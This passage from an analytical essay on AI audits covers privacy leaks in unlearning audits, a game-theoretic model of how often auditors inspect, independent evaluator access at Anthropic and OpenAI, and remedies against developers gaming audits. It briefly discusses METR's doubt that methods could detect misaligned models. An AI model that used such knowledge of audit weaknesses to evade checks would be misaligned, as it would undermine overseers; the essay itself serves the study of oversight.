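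When the forget set is at most a tenth of the training data, Tang and colleagues put κ at 0.2 or more for the most exposed examples. Ignoring the error terms, an audit with 80% power and a 5% Type I error rate would then give the auditor an advantage of at least 15 percentage points, which means guessing membership correctly at least 57.5% of the time instead of 50%.

Most retained examples have little in common with the forget set, so the proof implies almost no leak for them. The leak also shrinks roughly with the square root of the forget set's size, so audits of small deletion requests put other people's data at the greatest risk. Adding noise to the answers doesn't improve the trade-off, because it reduces the audit's power along with the leak, and sending more queries restores both.

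The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In experiments with 32 image classifiers and 128 simple networks trained on shopping records, more queries again made both the audit and the membership guesses more accurate. How much an audit of a large language model would reveal about its training data is unknown. This leakage matters most when the data is private. An audit of refusals may not face the same trade-off, since it doesn't need to detect the influence of particular training examples.

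### How often to inspect

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model unlearning audits as a game. The developer chooses ε, where a larger value means less thorough removal but a more accurate model. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of detecting incomplete removal is

1 − e^(−mε)

If each inspection costs c and the fine is p, the auditor's best response to a given ε is

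m = (1/ε) × ln(pε/c)

or no inspections at all if pε is below c. Here is what the formulas give when the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection:

| Developer's ε | Best number of inspections (on average) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 98% |

The number of inspections falls again at high ε because serious violations are easy to detect. As people ask for more data to be deleted, thorough unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the developer chooses a larger ε. According to the paper, the auditor can therefore inspect less as requests increase if fines are high and there are already many requests. If fines are low or requests are few, the auditor should inspect more as requests increase.

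Lin and colleagues also recommend announcing the number of inspections in advance, which always increases the auditor's payoff in their model. But that payoff includes revenue from fines, so an auditor who gives revenue enough weight will announce fewer inspections than they would have carried out without an announcement, and the developer will remove data less thoroughly. A regulator who mainly wants the data removed should be careful with the claim that disclosure is more cost-effective.

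The model assumes that every inspection uses the best possible test and that the inspections are independent. In practice, seven inspections with the same weak attack might all miss the same failure. The developer also fails the audit by failing any one inspection, so with seven independent tests at the 5% level, a developer who had removed the data perfectly would fail about 30% of the time. The main analysis avoids this by assuming almost no false alarms, so I would not use its formulas to set an inspection schedule.

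### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An auditor's level of access affects an audit's power mainly by changing the adversary's chance of reaching a failure. An auditor with access to training can also insert canaries at random and obtain control models, neither of which is possible through a developer's chatbot.

Companies began offering much more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require some redactions.

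Those redactions can be extensive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. This is much better than leaving the redactions undisclosed, but outsiders still can't check the reasoning.

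METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A separate METR review, published in October, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which in hypothesis-testing terms is a doubt about their statistical power.

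OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

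OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls far short of what the company promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in a US state. How much the audits reveal will depend on the standard auditors must meet, especially whether they must report which attacks they tried and how often those attacks find planted failures.

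### Comparing the remedies

Three remedies address different kinds of cheating:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan and model fixed in advance | The developer swapping models, or the auditor changing the rules after seeing results | A weak attack, or a model already tailored to known questions |
| Secret test items | The developer preparing the model for particular questions | False claims about how the developer trained the model |
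| Access to the training process | False claims about data and training, if the auditor can verify the records | Misleading choices of data, leaks of private data, and redactions |

For claims about capabilities or refusals, I think the auditor should publish commitments to both the test plan and the questions before the audit and reveal both afterwards, so that the developer can check that the auditor didn't change them. Questions revealed to the developer would no longer be suitable for later audits, so an auditor who wants to reuse them could show them only to a trusted third party. If the weights are open, the auditor can also run the test on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may see each question as soon as the auditor sends it.

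To verify a claim that training data has been removed, the auditor needs access to the training process as well. The auditor should help make the random choices before training starts, because they can't tell from a log handed over afterwards whether the developer made those choices fairly.
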